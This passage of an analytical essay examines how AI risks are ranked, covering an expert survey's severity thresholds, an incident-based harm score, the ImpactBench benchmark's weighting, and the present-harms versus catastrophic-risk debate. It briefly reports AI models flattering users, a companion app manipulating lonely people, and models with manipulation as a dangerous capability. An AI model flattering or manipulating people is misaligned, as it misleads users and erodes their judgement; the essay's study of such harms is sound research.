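The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and people affected by others' use of AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. Those affected by others' use generally scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, mostly scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that provide computing power and data were among the least vulnerable, usually scoring 2.

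The same split exists in aviation, where passengers face the danger and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries deal with this split through compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, and that AI has few equivalents. A developer that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost, while other people get most of the benefit. This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises for safety.

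The responsibility scores are better evidence about whom to ask for help than about whom to blame. The survey's definition of responsibility combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A developer could therefore score highly because it has the best engineers, even if it did nothing wrong. One expert rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, comparing them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try.

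Survey respondents also rated sectors of the economy, and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. They gave health care high scores for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, whose mistakes could quickly hurt a patient.

### Are a million deaths and $100 billion comparable?

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the first two thresholds were equally bad, each death would be as bad as losing $100,000. When American government agencies assess safety rules, they typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be as bad as losing more than $10 trillion, about a hundred times the financial threshold.

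The scale is also inconsistent. Its middle level, "substantial", starts at one casualty or a loss of $1 million, so a casualty at that level is worth ten times as much money as a death at the catastrophic level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Several experts noticed the problem while answering. One observed that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Another thought AI-assisted fraud had already passed the threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. A third asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI. A loss of $50 billion belonged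 to no level, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion.

A 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information could therefore mean a 12.8% chance of mass death, or almost no chance of mass death and a fair chance of large financial losses. The survey recorded the level each expert chose but not the kind of harm behind that choice. Asking experts for a separate probability for each kind of harm would be easy in a future survey and would make the answers much more useful.

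This ambiguity also weakens one of the study's policy conclusions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. That is plainly true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is a loss of $100 billion. Several hurricanes have caused losses that large in the United States without leading to a ban on building on the coast.

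The percentages themselves are open to doubt. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who study a risk may worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions did. The number of experts per risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five that stayed above 10%. All the answers date from 2025, before the most capable agents of 2026 existed.

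### Can manipulation or lost trust register?

The experts judged severity in ten areas. Four cover damage to property, infrastructure, the environment and people's finances. The other six cover physical injury, harmful content, unequal treatment, rights, democracy and privacy. None of the ten is psychological harm, and none is explicitly about what people know or whom they believe.

The content area can still capture lost trust, because it covers more than offensive material. Its highest level includes a global "breakdown of truth and trust" in which people can't tell what the facts are. False information ranked in the top five, and 21.6% of the experts named the loss of a shared reality among their three greatest concerns. But the wording is better suited to dramatic collapse. A care worker whose genuine video nobody believes has lost credibility, and thousands of such cases would be hard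 to place on a scale that describes misinformation, incitement and civil war.

The scale covers democracy and money, so manipulation can count when it is used to win an election or take someone's savings. Manipulation is also part of the definition of dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe. But a companion app that makes lonely people feel guilty about saying goodbye would hardly count, because it causes neither an injury nor a large financial loss.

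In their comments, one expert who rated the loss of human agency counted suicides linked to using AI as a therapist. Another, who rated overreliance, counted the cost of lawyers relying on court documents with invented content, which could exceed $10,000 in a single case. These are real harms, but counting them does not capture the harm to the widower who stops seeing his friends or the woman who loses confidence in her own judgement.

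This may help to explain why overreliance, which includes emotional dependence, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing something the scale missed, or that some risks outside their own field came to mind more easily. Researchers could test these explanations by asking half of a new panel to use the existing scale and the other half to use one that adds psychological and epistemic harm. If overreliance ranked much higher on the expanded scale, the original scale was the reason for its low rank.

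AI welfare has a similar problem. None of the ten areas treats an AI system as something that could be harmed, so the experts had to adapt the column on human rights. The team left these ratings out of its main charts and warned that they don't mean AI welfare is unimportant.

### Ranking harms from incident reports

Harms can also be ranked using real incidents, which may seem a firmer basis than opinions about the future. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository. It first ordered nine groups of people by how severe harm to them is considered, from least to most: artists, the subjects of AI systems, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, governments and the general public. It then looked at which groups each kind of harm fell on.

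Their formula, which they derive from a measure of income inequality, reduces to something simple:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, because it fell mostly on the general public and others near the top of the order. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73. Harm to autonomy scored 0.53, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

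The score therefore depends on who suffers a harm, not how badly. More deaths among artists would lower the score for physical harm, because artists have the lowest rank. A larger number of incidents doesn't raise the score either. Violations of human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but scored only 0.67.

Vei and colleagues say that their order of groups is only an illustration. When they randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms barely changed, and they conclude that the method is robust. But such small changes are a weak test. Reversing the whole order turns every score into 1 minus itself, so political and economic harm, ranked first, would trade places with financial harm, ranked last. Vei and colleagues calculate that political and economic harm could score as low as 0.13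 or as high as 0.86.

The method would be more useful with a measure of how bad each incident was. Vei and colleagues explain that the method can use the severity ratings from the MIT tracker in place of the order of groups, which would remove the oddity about artists. It would still miss harms that nobody reports as incidents, such as slow damage to people's judgement or a growing queue at a tribunal.

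### Who should choose the weights?

Benchmarks that rate AI models face the same difficulty. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of whether a model's behaviour helps or harms people. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' own learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time.

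The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harm but by only 15.9 in how helpful they were. Their ranking changed with the choice of benchmark, the age of the imagined user and the weight given to each measure. For example, suppose one model scores 75 for helpfulness and 40 for avoiding harm, while another scores 65 and 60. With equal weights, the second model scores higher overall, by 62.5 to 57.5. If helpfulness counts for three-quarters of the total, the first scores higher, by about 66 to 64.

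A developer could therefore choose the weights that favour its own model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues make this harder by publishing the measures and transcripts behind each total. Another protection is to report how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking. In the made-up example, the second model leads unless helping gets more than two-thirds of the weight, and a buyer learns more from that threshold than from either total. A model that does better on both measures leads whatever weights are used.

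Surveys of the public could supply weights, but they often measure only how worried people are. Worry combines how likely people think a harm is, how bad they think it would be and how recently they heard about it. Someone may worry more about robots taking over than about flattery from an assistant because she has seen the first in films and hasn't noticed the second. Participants in the sycophancy experiments often called flattering models objective, so a survey of satisfied users could easily fail to detect the problem. But the public knows things about loneliness, embarrassment and lost friendships that a panel of AI specialists may not.

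It would make sense for experts to estimate how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect, and for a representative group of citizens to judge how much worse a permanent loss is than a temporary one, or how many unwanted phone bills are as bad as a lasting illness. The citizens should discuss real cases before answering, because people seldom have a ready opinion about such comparisons. A majority vote shouldn't settle everything, because most people will never develop delusions or appear in a sexual deepfake, and they may give too little weight to harms that happen to others.

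### Present harms or catastrophic risks?

The longest-running dispute about priorities is between people who want to deal first with harms AI is already causing and people who want to focus on preventing a catastrophe.

The best case for starting with present harms is that we can find the victims, study the cause and check whether a remedy works. When Anthropic trained its models against flattery on relationship questions, it could measure the reduction. Nobody can check in the same way whether a safeguard lowered the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 7%. If priorities depend on multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss, whoever imagines the largest loss will win the argument. Dealing with present harms also produces trained inspectors, liability rules and reliable incident reports, which would help in a worse emergency. And the people whom AI is harming now have a justified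 complaint against anyone who knew and did nothing.

The best case for putting catastrophes first is that even sceptical estimates imply many deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. If the lowest probability applies to that threshold, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths. A lender can withdraw an unfair model and compensate the borrowers, but society may not be able to correct its mistakes after a catastrophe. Future victims can't bring lawsuits or give interviews, so courts and politicians have little reason to act for them until it is too late.

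Both sides can accept the same facts. Much of their disagreement is about whether we can trust very small probabilities and whether we know how to reduce them. A project that cut the 0.01% risk by a hundredth would save an expected 800 lives, which could make it an excellent use of money. But the size of the threatened loss is no reason to fund a project that wouldn't reduce the risk. The Delphi study can't settle this, because it didn't cover which safeguards would work.

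The two sides compete most directly when they draw on the same limited resource. A government institute with 20 researchers can't assign them all to both emotional dependence and biological weapons. Legislators have limited days for debate, and a safety team has limited computing power for tests. The International AI Safety Report made such a choice when it dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition. Sometimes a measure against one harm worsens another. For example, a company that reads users' conversations to detect plans for an attack reduces their privacy.

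The two aims compete much less when one measure serves both. Saeri and colleagues observe that safeguards built into a model can reduce many risks at once. Tests for deception and manipulation help protect both the phone company's customers and anyone a more dangerous system might try to deceive. Independent audits and legal protection for whistleblowers do too. The aims also compete little when they need different people. A competition authority investigating the market power of AI companies rarely needs the engineers who protect models from theft.

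When different kinds of harm do compete for resources, giving everything to one side is usually a mistake. The first few researchers on a neglected problem tend to learn more than the last few added to a crowded one, so the institute with 20 researchers would probably do better to split them. It could reserve a few places for each kind of harm and assign the rest each year according to what the previous year's work achieved. For catastrophic risks, it would have to judge that work by intermediate results, such as whether a safeguard withstood a determined attempt to break it.
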